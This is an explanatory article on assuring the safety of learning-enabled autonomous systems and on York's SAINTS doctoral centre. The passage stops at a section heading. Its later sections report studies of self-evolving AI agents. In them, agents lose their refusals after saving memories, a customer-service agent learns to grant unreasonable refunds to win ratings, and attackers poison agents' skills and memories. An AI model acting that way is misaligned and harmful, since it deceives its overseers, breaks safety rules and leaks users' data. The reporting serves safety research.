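# Safety assurance for autonomous systems that keep learning, and the SAINTS doctoral centre at York

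## What assurance is, and what changes when a system keeps learning

Safety assurance is the work of using argument and evidence to build justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. It developed around machines whose design was finished before anyone used them, so the machine that went into service was the same one an inspector had examined. Machine learning makes this harder to guarantee for robots, vehicles and medical devices, because their makers can keep changing how they behave after approval, and some designs alter their own behaviour during use. Engineers and regulators therefore have to find a way to keep an approval meaningful while the system it covers keeps changing.

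An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each move. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes the result as a program that completes a task although nobody wrote exact instructions for it.

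The model is usually one part of a larger machine. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network with more than two million parameters takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the nose wheel is from the runway centreline. An ordinary controller then steers the aircraft. They wanted confidence that the aircraft would stay within two metres of the centreline, which is a property of the aircraft rather than the network. They define assurance as providing justified confidence that an item has a property of this kind.

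Certification, which is narrower than assurance, is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) describes two steps in aviation certification: the authority accepts that a design complies with the standards, and each product must then conform to the accepted design. Learning complicates the second step, because a unit that has changed its own parameters since leaving the factory may no longer match the accepted design.

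A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work at York's SAINTS doctoral centre, use this established definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* faults one recent safety case for an AI system because it linked a claim directly to evidence without explaining why the evidence supported the claim. In *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby made a related complaint that older standards leave claims and arguments implicit, which makes it hard to tell whether a given piece of evidence serves its purpose.

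An invented example shows the parts. A hospital group runs 200 delivery robots, each working 10 hours a day, so the fleet logs 2,000 hours a day. Every robot carries a person detector, a machine-learning model that misses 1% of encounters: one time in a hundred it fails to register a person who is there. The manufacturer retrains the detector monthly. Each robot also learns for itself, while driving, how fast to go in each corridor. The fleet and its figures are made up, though the trade is not. Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries with its Moxi robot, a figure that Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, cite as a sign of how far such machines have moved out of demonstrations. A safety case for one of the invented robots might read, in miniature:

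- Claim: in this hospital, the robot does not hit people at a speed that injures them.
- Argument: the robot brakes whenever its detector reports a person ahead, and misses are rare enough, and corridor speeds low enough, that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Evidence: trials in which the installed detector missed 1% of encounters, and braking tests at the corridor speeds set in the factory.

The middle line is needed because a missed person is not necessarily struck, and whether 1% is tolerable depends on speed, braking distance and how often robots and people meet. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

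### What the approval of fixed software relies on

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) is a study by Honeywell and NASA for the American aviation regulator. It reduces the traditional approach to one idea, that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins.

In practice, engineers freeze the configuration by recording the exact version of the code, settings and hardware, and they ship the same version they test. They also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that would fail if the software didn't meet it. Evidence such as last year's test report then still applies to the item in service, because neither the item nor its job has changed.

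Aviation has the most developed form of this. Its foundational software standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for developers and grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives a developer must meet, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). The scheme suits conventional programming, in which, according to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), developers implement requirements as explicit instructions and so control each line of code.

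Tracing fails even for a neural network that never changes after training. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, concedes that a designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe a trained network, or trace its thousands of weights to higher-level requirements. The roadmap tentatively proposes extensive stress testing of the component, with further tests of the system and the aircraft around it. Relying more on testing is a reasonable fallback when engineers cannot explain how a model works inside, but the results apply only to the model they tested.

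Learning after deployment therefore removes what support machine learning had left for the safety claim. In the hospital example, once the manufacturer installs next month's detector, the 1% figure describes a model that no robot in the fleet still runs. The braking tests go out of date less noticeably, as each robot drifts away from its factory speeds. The claim may still be true, but the evidence on file no longer shows that it is. Asaadi and colleagues warn that a system's evolution can invalidate an assurance case that an authority has already accepted. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), lists model updates among the changes to which AI-based systems may be sensitive.

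More testing does not easily fix this. A learned speed is a real number, so it can take infinitely many values even within a narrow permitted range. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that no programme of review, test or conventional analysis can show that every requirement holds at all of them. The tester also has to know the right answer to mark a test as passed or failed. After weeks of learning, nobody can observe exactly what state the system has reached, so it is hard to say what output to expect. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a shift from testing towards mathematical analysis, but admit that some of the techniques this needs did not exist when they wrote.

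Monthly updates also leave too little time to gather evidence. Eide and Holt propose that a robot working with conditional autonomy among people in an institution should be permitted only after at least 400 supervised hours on the task at the site, though they do not claim to have validated that number. One of the invented robots, working 10 hours a day, would need 40 days. Because the manufacturer replaces the detector monthly, the record would always span at least two detectors.

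### Four cases of change

Rushby's *Certifying for the Unexpected* places adaptive systems at the far end of a continuum of designs that delay when software reaches its final configuration. Four cases along this continuum differ in who controls the change and whether anyone can test it in time.

| Case | Who decides on the change | How often | Can a test come before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model in a changing world | Nobody changes the model; the surroundings change | At any time, often without notice | Only for changes that someone foresees |
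| Periodic retraining | The developer | On a schedule; monthly for the invented detector | Yes, for every version |
| Online learning on one unit | The unit's learning rule, within limits the developer chose | Continually, perhaps on every trip | For the learning rule, not for each version |
| Learning shared across a fleet | A pooling rule, or a person who controls its releases | Whenever units exchange what they have learned | Only if someone holds the pooled update back |

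Freezing a model removes the risk of its configuration changing, though Wilkinson and colleagues say the developer should also show that the means of updating is switched off, so that the system cannot become adaptive by accident. A frozen model is still exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data on which the developer trained it and the data it now receives. Fixed systems rely on the assumption that the environment stays constant. Wilkinson and colleagues include the machine's own sensors and actuators in that environment, so a scratched camera lens counts as a change.

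With periodic retraining, the developer collects data from the system in use, trains a new version and releases it. Each version is frozen while it runs, so the old assumptions hold between releases but fail at each release. The FAA treats this as manageable provided every new version goes through safety assurance, but notes that the time this takes limits how often a developer can update. The new version also needs testing on old tasks because retraining can erase earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

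Online learning has no release step. The robot changes its parameters or stored experience as it operates, so after the first day the invented hospital group owns 200 slightly different machines. The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, and concludes that assurance "will need to address the learning itself". The manufacturer then has to show that the rule for choosing corridor speeds cannot produce an unsafe set, whatever the robot encounters, rather than show that one particular set is safe.

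Sharing what robots learn across a fleet multiplies the consequences of a mistake. Suppose one robot learns on a quiet night shift that a certain corridor is clear and can be taken fast. Alone, it operates with that mistake for 10 hours a day. If every robot receives the lesson, the fleet operates with it for 2,000 robot-hours a day. The fairly obvious remedy is to test the pooled lesson before releasing it to the fleet, which amounts to periodic retraining with a different source of data.

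Eide and Holt, writing for the company Wybe Labs in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, draw almost the same four distinctions and set a maximum level of autonomy for each. On their scale from A0 (a person drives remotely) to A5 (no supervision at all), a robot with a frozen model may reach A4, and so may one whose updates pass through a gate. On-site learning lowers the maximum to A3, and fleet learning lowers it to A2 unless each site approves the updates separately. The exact levels are a matter of judgement, but their order follows how much testing can be done before use, which seems right. A single machine can also fall under several cases at once. The invented robot's detector is retrained periodically, while the robot learns its corridor speeds online, so an assurance plan that applied either case to the whole robot would be wrong about one of these parts.

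Most deployed systems described as "learning" probably belong to the retraining case, although nobody appears to have published a count. The best evidence comes from aviation. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that flight controllers with true learning algorithms had not been deployed commercially after five decades of research, and blamed the certification process. In 2016 Wilkinson and colleagues still found no use of adaptive systems in civil aviation. In 2024 the FAA classed systems that learn in operation as a research topic, and a NASA report on the evidence that certification would need concentrates on networks that are static after offline training. Aviation is an unusually cautious industry, so these sources are weak evidence about warehouse robots or consumer products.

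### The case for letting a system learn at all

A model can become less safe even if its manufacturer forbids any change to it. If the hospital opens a ward where patients use a low wheelchair that hardly appeared in the training data, the unchanged detector may miss far more than 1% of encounters with those patients. Ellis and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy on held-out data can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the past.

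*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning for deployed reinforcement-learning systems (systems that learn by trial and reward), takes the argument further. It accepts that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. But when the world changes, the policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, and the paper counts both as safety risks. The point about degradation is persuasive, but the point about intervention is weaker, because intervention includes a developer retraining the model and testing the new version before anyone relies on it, which is the most controllable way to change a system. The argument is therefore a good reason not to freeze a model forever. Whether the system should also change itself between releases depends on how fast its surroundings change compared with the release schedule.

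Control engineering gives some idea of when a system should keep learning. Wilkinson and colleagues report that a controller which refines its parameters from the machine's actual response may cope with changes its designers never anticipated. Refinement may bring no benefit if the designers already know the machine's dynamics well, and if it is slow it can leave the controller less robust than a fixed one. In many designs, a controller that adapts quickly may behave unacceptably while it adjusts, but a more stable one spends longer with the wrong settings.

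Even when a system adapts successfully, its old approval does not automatically carry over. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their environment, separates adaptation from assurance renewal, which is the work of finding out whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim. It warns that successful adaptation is no evidence that the claim can be inherited. Within weeks, the invented robots could learn to drive faster along corridors and deliver sooner. The learning would have done what its designers wanted, but nobody would have tested the brakes at the new speeds.

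## The SAINTS doctoral centre at York

The University of York runs a doctoral centre, SAINTS (Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems), to train people in the skilled work of renewing a system's assurance after it changes. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's research funding body, funds SAINTS under grant EP/Y030540/1 as one of its AI Centres for Doctoral Training. Ibrahim Habli, a computer scientist who specialises in safety-critical systems, directs the centre. Its first students started in September 2024. The centre claims on its University of York page, *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance*, to be the first multidisciplinary PhD programme in the UK to deal only with the safety of AI.

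In the outline bid, which UKRI (2023) published in summary, Habli's team used the example of an AI service that screens for cancer. The service would have to change as clinical practice and medical knowledge changed, without endangering patients or building in racial or economic inequalities. The team named periodic retraining and online learning as ways such systems change. They also noted that people adapt to a system even when its software stays the same. As users learn how well it performs, they may trust it with more, for instance by moving from supervised to fully autonomous driving. In the invented hospital, nurses who have never seen a robot fail to stop may no longer step aside. A safety case based on them stepping aside would then be wrong, even if nobody had retrained the robot.

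### Where the centre came from and who pays for it

SAINTS grew out of an older partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research. According to the foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page, the partnership followed the charity's review of robotics and autonomous systems, and the project runs from 2017 to 2028. The partnership began as the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. Habli was the programme's research director when UKRI announced the award, according to both the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023) and Lloyd's Register Foundation. By then he and his York colleagues had published AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components.

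In 2024 York and the foundation opened the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which builds on the programme's work. The University of York's launch announcement, *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy*, lists post-deployment assurance first among the centre's three research priorities. The centre does research, publishes free guidance and trains people who already work with autonomous systems, whereas SAINTS trains doctoral students. The two share many staff. John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, is also listed as a research co-lead of SAINTS, and Ana MacIntosh helps run both.

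UKRI chose SAINTS in a competition. It invited 32 teams to submit full proposals after panel meetings in April 2023, and funded 12 of them that autumn. On the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UKRI announced £117 million for the 12 centres and reported a further £110 million in cash and in-kind contributions from partners. The public funding averages £9.75 million per centre, but UKRI did not say how much York would receive.

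The foundation values its grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, yet calls the present Centre for Assuring Autonomy a £10 million partnership. The larger figure presumably includes the earlier programme, since the centre did not exist in 2017, but the foundation does not give separate amounts for the two. Irwin and Joan Jacobs gave another £2 million for a scholarship programme that supports SAINTS.

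York's assurance work is much larger than any one of these awards. In an interview published with the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, MacIntosh says York initiatives have attracted more than £75 million since 2017 for research, education and impact. In one recent project, the University of York team has £460,000 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder, to study in simulation how the most capable general-purpose AI models could safely be part of an automated driving system.

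### How the training works

The centre aims to recruit about 12 students a year for five years, or 60 in all, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT* answers to applicants. These are targets, not enrolment figures. If every intake so far had met its target, about 36 students would have started by autumn 2026. Applications for 2026–27 have closed, and the next competition is due to open in November or December 2026, according to the university's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* page.

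A full-time student has four years to write an 80,000-word thesis. Entrants may come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy or sociology, and those who can't program take a week-long course before they begin. The centre invites the strongest applicants to a group event, where staff watch how they work with other people. Students settle their projects with supervisors after they have accepted a place, so they don't have to find a supervisor or bring a finished proposal when they apply.

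Taught courses and team exercises take up much of the first six months, with group and individual assessments. Colin Paterson, who designs the programme, wants the shared modules to let people from different disciplines "speak the same language". For example, a lawyer arguing about the invented robot has to know that a 1% miss rate measures missed detections rather than injuries, and an engineer has to know what a court would ask after an injury.

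Students then spend an increasing share of their time on research, including "research exchanges" in which they work for a company or a public body. Each student also prepares a plan for doing the research responsibly and writes reflections on time spent with partners. Jenn Chubb, a sociologist who coordinates this part of the training, explains in the University of York's *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb* that safety research should itself serve the public interest and respond to the needs of different groups. That aim is broad, and a written plan can easily become a formality, so the plan's value depends on whether a supervisor would let it change the project.

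### Why a safety centre recruits lawyers, philosophers and sociologists

Some decisions about a changing system remain open after the engineers have measured everything they can. Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital robots offers a new person detector. Tests cover 10,000 encounters, 500 of them with wheelchair users, and give these invented results:

| People encountered | Encounters | Missed by the old detector | Missed by the new detector |
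|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 9,500 | 95 | 60 |
| In a wheelchair | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 80 |

The new detector misses 0.8% of people overall, down from 1%, but it misses 4% of wheelchair users, up from 1%. The manufacturer should improve it until it is better for everyone, and often that will be possible. Until then, the hospital has to run one detector or the other, and either choice puts some people at higher risk than the alternative would.

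It is unclear who may accept the new risk on behalf of the patients. The manufacturer knows the figures best but earns money from the update. The hospital is responsible for its patients but benefits from quicker deliveries. A regulator has public authority but might not examine every monthly release. The patients bear the risk, but many of next month's patients have not yet been admitted, so nobody can ask them whether they accept it.

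Philosophers have long argued over whether a gain for many people can justify a loss for a few who never agreed to it. The legal questions are who must compensate a wheelchair user the robot hits, and whether the hospital took on that responsibility when it installed the update. Phillip Morgan, the centre's law lead, thinks that replacing human agents with AI will affect tort, the law of compensation for wrongs, in ways lawyers have yet to work out. The University of York's advertisement for a law student, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), compares the present with earlier industrial revolutions, which led to major changes across many areas of law.

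Sociologists study how institutions reach such decisions, and whose interests they overlook. In the University of York's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training*, Chubb describes the task as exploring who benefits from AI "and who gets left behind". In the example, that task begins with the table, because a team that reported only the bottom row would have presented the update simply as an improvement. SAINTS cannot settle the question by training people, since a doctorate does not give anyone the authority to accept a risk for someone else, but the training can make it more likely that somebody asks for the wheelchair figures before the release.

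### Partners on both sides of regulation

The University of York lists 35 partner organisations. They include the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, and the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law. The list also includes firms that these bodies oversee. Two partners, Ufonia and Paige, develop AI for healthcare, and any company that sells diagnostic software in Britain must meet the MHRA's requirements. The Health and Safety Executive oversees manufacturers such as Jaguar Land Rover and BAE Systems as employers.

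Firms gain early access to research and to possible recruits. NATS, which runs air traffic control for much of the UK's airspace and handles about 2.5 million flights in a typical year, expects to rely more on AI and must get approval for its systems. Sarah Dow, a research manager there, told University of York interviewers that being able to assure the AI-based parts of these systems will be essential. Regulators gain contact with people who understand how a learned system changes, which they need to judge a manufacturer's evidence for themselves. Students get data, case studies and placements that a university could not supply alone, and many partners expect to offer them jobs.

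This arrangement raises a question of independence. The centre offers partners an "instrumental role" in helping students identify safety problems, according to the University of York's *Join SAINTS as a partner* page. A student who depends on a firm's data, and hopes to work there, has a reason to avoid conclusions that would embarrass it. Even without suppressing findings, the firm can keep the student from studying its worst failures by declining to share data on them. Graduates who join a regulator may later have to assess a company where they did a placement.

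The centre has some protection against company influence because UKRI funds the studentships, so students do not need a partner's sponsorship to continue, and because the partners include organisations with opposing interests. Excluding industry would also make the research harder, since the companies that operate deployed systems hold most of the evidence on how those systems change. The partner list is not evidence that any firm has influenced a result. The University of York calls the neighbouring Centre for Assuring Autonomy "neutral, independent", but the university's own description cannot establish that. Outsiders could judge independence better by reading the partnership terms, especially on whether a company may delay or block a paper, and a declaration of placements in each thesis.

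### How much of the research concerns systems that learn

SAINTS has two research themes, lifelong safety and the safety of increasingly autonomous systems. The first covers safe retraining, continual learning, monitoring in service, testing for uncertain environments, and dynamic safety cases, which developers revise as operational data arrive. It also covers whether a system remains socially and ethically acceptable. The second theme covers people and machines working together: how control passes safely between them, how a person can oversee a system effectively, and who remains responsible. Only the lifelong safety theme deals directly with learning after deployment, which is one of its several subjects.

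The themes are aims, and it is too early to judge the centre by its theses, because a full-time student from the first intake would normally finish in 2028 and one from the last in 2032. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is one of the papers to come out of SAINTS so far. Feakins wrote it with Habli and Morgan, a computer scientist and a lawyer from the centre's leadership. It discusses how to argue that an AI system is safe, whether or not the system keeps learning, so it belongs to AI safety in general, though one paper cannot show how the centre divides its effort.

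"AI safety" also has a narrower meaning at York than in much of the public debate. MacIntosh is not worried that robots and AI will "run away by themselves", and Habli hopes that politicians and billionaires will tire of talking about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Both prefer to concentrate on particular uses of AI and the harm they can do. The University of York reading list for applicants is broader. It includes work on sepsis treatment and the limits of legal personality, as well as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

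General work on safety arguments is still useful for systems that learn. The safety case that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* faulted was missing the reasoning from evidence to claim. An expert reviewing a fixed system might supply that reasoning once. The hospital's reviewer would have to supply it again every month, and could not tell which claims a new detector had affected unless somebody had written down why the old test results supported those claims.

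## Finding the ways in which learning can make a system unsafe

Engineers need to know how a system's learning could lead to injury before they can limit or test what it learns. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to find this out. One common method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst lists the harms to prevent and draws the loops of commands and feedback that should prevent them. For each command, the analyst then asks whether harm could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late.

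Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 applications of STPA to systems with machine-learning parts. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation, so the rest left out places where a learned fault can start. If a hospital robot brakes too late, for example, the cause may lie in its training data. Qi and colleagues therefore added control loops for preparing data and training the model, and tried the extended analysis on an automatic emergency braking system.

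For a system that keeps learning, the analysis must also treat every update as a command. Releasing a new person detector can lead to an injury, as can withholding one after the hospital opens a new ward or releasing one before the staff have been told how it behaves. For each case, the analyst has to work out how it could arise, what anyone would notice, and which later safeguard might catch it.

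### Forgetting through shared weights

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one set of parameters, also called weights. Training measures the network's errors as a single number, the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. That direction comes from the gradient, which records how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. One training step on new data is:

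θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step and ∇L_new for the gradient of the loss on the new data. Catastrophic forgetting can happen because the rule doesn't use the old data. If a weight that helps the detector recognise wheelchairs also affects how it recognises walkers in dim light, a long run of night images will move that weight to suit the walkers, even if this makes the detector worse at recognising wheelchairs.

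Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on the old task, the weights sit near a minimum of the old loss, so moving weight i away from its old value θ∗ᵢ raises that loss roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. The rise is steep for some weights and almost flat for others. EWC adds an estimate of this cost to the new loss:

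L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the weights. Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, it matches the curvature of the old task's loss, so it measures how important weight i is to that task. The engineer chooses λ to set how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

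A network with a single weight, θ, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the best value of θ is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new task, whose loss is ½(θ − 1)². The total loss is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λF). If λF is 0, the weight moves all the way to 1 and the network loses the old skill. If λF is 1, the weight stops halfway, and if λF is 9, it reaches only 0.1 and the network barely learns the new task. Researchers call the ability to keep old skills stability and the ability to learn new ones plasticity. EWC relies on a large network having many weights that matter little to the old task and can therefore move freely.

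This worked fairly well in the original experiments. On a series of scrambled handwritten-digit tasks, a penalty that restricted all weights equally kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC let it learn the second task and retain the first. The network was also trained on sets of ten Atari games. Each game's score was capped at human level, which counted as 1. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1 because the network kept forgetting how to play earlier games. With EWC, it learned to play several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit tests in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

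A simpler method, experience replay, has worked better in recent research on robots. It stores some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into the new training data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the two methods on large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models learned simulated handling tasks one after another. On one set of tasks, the success rate of one model, Pi0, on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points without protection and 61 points with EWC. It did not fall when about a fifth of the old data was replayed. A second model, GR00T N1.5, lost 75 points without protection, 77 with EWC and less than one with replay.

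Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They taught one model five single-arm tasks in sequence. Without protection against forgetting, it finished with an average score of 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for models that each learned a single task. With replay, it scored 97.2. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations make forgetting look milder than it is, because the simulated tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the model's original training data. In both papers, the unprotected models forgot badly and replay largely solved the problem, so the papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

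Replay protects only what somebody stored, though. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average. If 500 of the 10,000 encounters in the hospital robots' old training data were with wheelchair users, a random 2% sample would keep about ten of those. Both robot studies measured whole tasks, so neither shows whether ten examples would protect a rare group within a task. A hospital may also want images of its patients deleted, which would make them unavailable for replay. Forgetting doesn't show until the forgotten situation comes up again, so the best chance of catching it is to test the old situations separately before release.

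### A month of quiet nights

Suppose the hospital moves most robot deliveries to the night, when the corridors are clear. The robots do well then, so staff give them more night work, and more of the next month's data comes from the night. The manufacturer collects 100,000 encounters, of which only 200 involve a wheelchair user. Training lowers the average loss over all these examples, and 99.8% of them involve people who are walking.

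The result is the new detector from the earlier comparison, which misses 0.63% of people on foot and 4% of wheelchair users where the old one missed 1% of both. Its overall miss rate depends on who is in the corridor:

| Place | Encounters with wheelchair users | Missed by the old detector | Missed by the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night corridors | 0.2% | 1% | 0.64% |
| Release test | 5% | 1% | 0.80% |
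| Rehabilitation ward by day | 40% | 1% | 1.98% |

The new detector performs better on average than the old one wherever wheelchair users make up less than about 11% of encounters, but on the rehabilitation ward it misses almost twice as many people. The fleet's overall figures for the month would still look good, because nearly all the driving happens at night. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, might not reveal the fault, since the training data already includes wheelchairs. A release test that reports results for wheelchair users separately would catch it, provided the test includes enough of them.

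### Wrong labels and feedback loops

Retraining also needs labels, the correct answers for the examples. Paying people to label the images from 2,000 robot-hours a day would be slow and expensive, so the manufacturer may be tempted to take labels from the robots' own records. Suppose its software labels a corridor as empty whenever the detector reported nobody and the robot touched nothing. If the detector misses a wheelchair user who gets out of the way in time, the images of that person enter the training data labelled as an empty corridor.

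At a miss rate of 4%, this could happen in up to one wheelchair encounter in 25. These labelling errors all concern people the detector has already missed. Unlike random errors, which would partly cancel out, they make further misses more likely when the detector is retrained on them. If the manufacturer scores the new detector against the same labels, it will count those misses as correct answers. The manufacturer needs labels from another source, such as people who check a sample of the images.

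Some robots already learn from data that no person has labelled. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe one system that looks for situations it handles poorly, collects data on them and trains itself on that data. In another, the model from each round of training generates the demonstrations for the next. These methods have greatly improved performance, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot can be confident but wrong when it assesses its own failures, and that learning from a wrong assessment can compromise safety.

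The EU's AI Act has a rule about feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it learns from next. A robot's movements can create such a loop, just as labels can. Suppose each robot raises its speed in corridors where it rarely has to brake. It doesn't brake for people it fails to detect, so a corridor where it misses many wheelchair users looks clear, and the robot learns to drive faster there. The detector and the speed rule might each pass a separate test and still produce the highest speeds where detection is worst. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a general reason for testing skills in combination, which is that the timing and physical effects of one skill can invalidate the assumptions of another. A fixed speed limit would limit the harm, and an independent count of people in the corridor could reveal the loop.

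### Experiments on agents that learn from experience

Much of the direct evidence that learning while in use can make a system less safe comes from software agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They studied agents that retrained their own model, stored memories, built tools or rearranged their workflow.

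In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before these rounds, but 54.4% afterwards, when given the saved strategies. The model's weights had not changed. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

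Learning can make a system unsafe suddenly. In one simulation, a customer-service agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten queries are a coarse measure, but the logs make this explanation credible. Models that retrained themselves became less safe gradually. A monthly test has a fair chance of detecting a gradual decline, but an agent that fails the day after its test may operate for weeks before the next one.

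*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for the same problem and describes how it arises through an agent's memory. The agent stores interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones that resemble its current task. Good feedback shows that an action pleased someone once, but it is weak evidence that the action will be safe in the next situation.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, then asked whether harmless experience alone could do damage. They let agents built on seven language models accumulate experience from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful instructions. Every model carried out more of these than before. To check that longer prompts were not the cause, the team replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of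 the same length. The table gives the share of harmful household instructions that five of the models carried out before learning, and then how far each kind of added text moved that share, in percentage points:

| Model | Share before learning | Change with harmless experience | Change with extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | +8.9 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | +7.8 | 0 |
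| GPT-4o | 21.2% | +6.7 | +2.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | +2.6 | −2.6 |

The extra text had little consistent effect, so the content of the experience seems to be responsible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a record of finished tasks shows an agent how to proceed but not when to stop. Retrieving more of these records made the harmful behaviour worse. Adding records of refusals limited it, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so rates may differ for newer ones. The comparison within each model is still convincing, because only the text in the prompt changed.

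### Deliberate poisoning

These failures can occur without an attack, but an attacker can also cause them in the same way. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn finished tasks into skills, which are written procedures for later use. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone innocently asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

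Their benchmark contains 25 sequences of tasks. In each, the agent gets nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, in alternating groups of three. The researchers then erase everything except the skills the agent has written and give it three more harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tried wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the final harmless tasks. Learning made the agents better at the harmless work in 15 combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness would often have approved the change. All the agents ran on the same language model, so the counts may not apply to agents built on other models.

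Mao and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it. On one agent, it cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. Other attacks may be harder to screen out. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that adds many near-copies of a memory holding a safety rule, so that the agent's routine memory clean-up merges or deletes the original. There is still little research on direct attacks of this kind.

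A visitor could poison the data that hospital robots learn from without using a computer. By clearing a busy junction for the robots every evening, the visitor could teach them that it is always empty, and the records would look like ordinary traffic. Limiting how much the data from any one place or week can change a setting would weaken the attack, but undoing it is harder. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that one success is enough to prove that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place where the bad lesson could resurface. They drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on such repairs. If the robots pool what they learn, deleting the lesson from one of them leaves 199 copies, along with any model the manufacturer has since trained on their data.

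### How far the results carry over to robots

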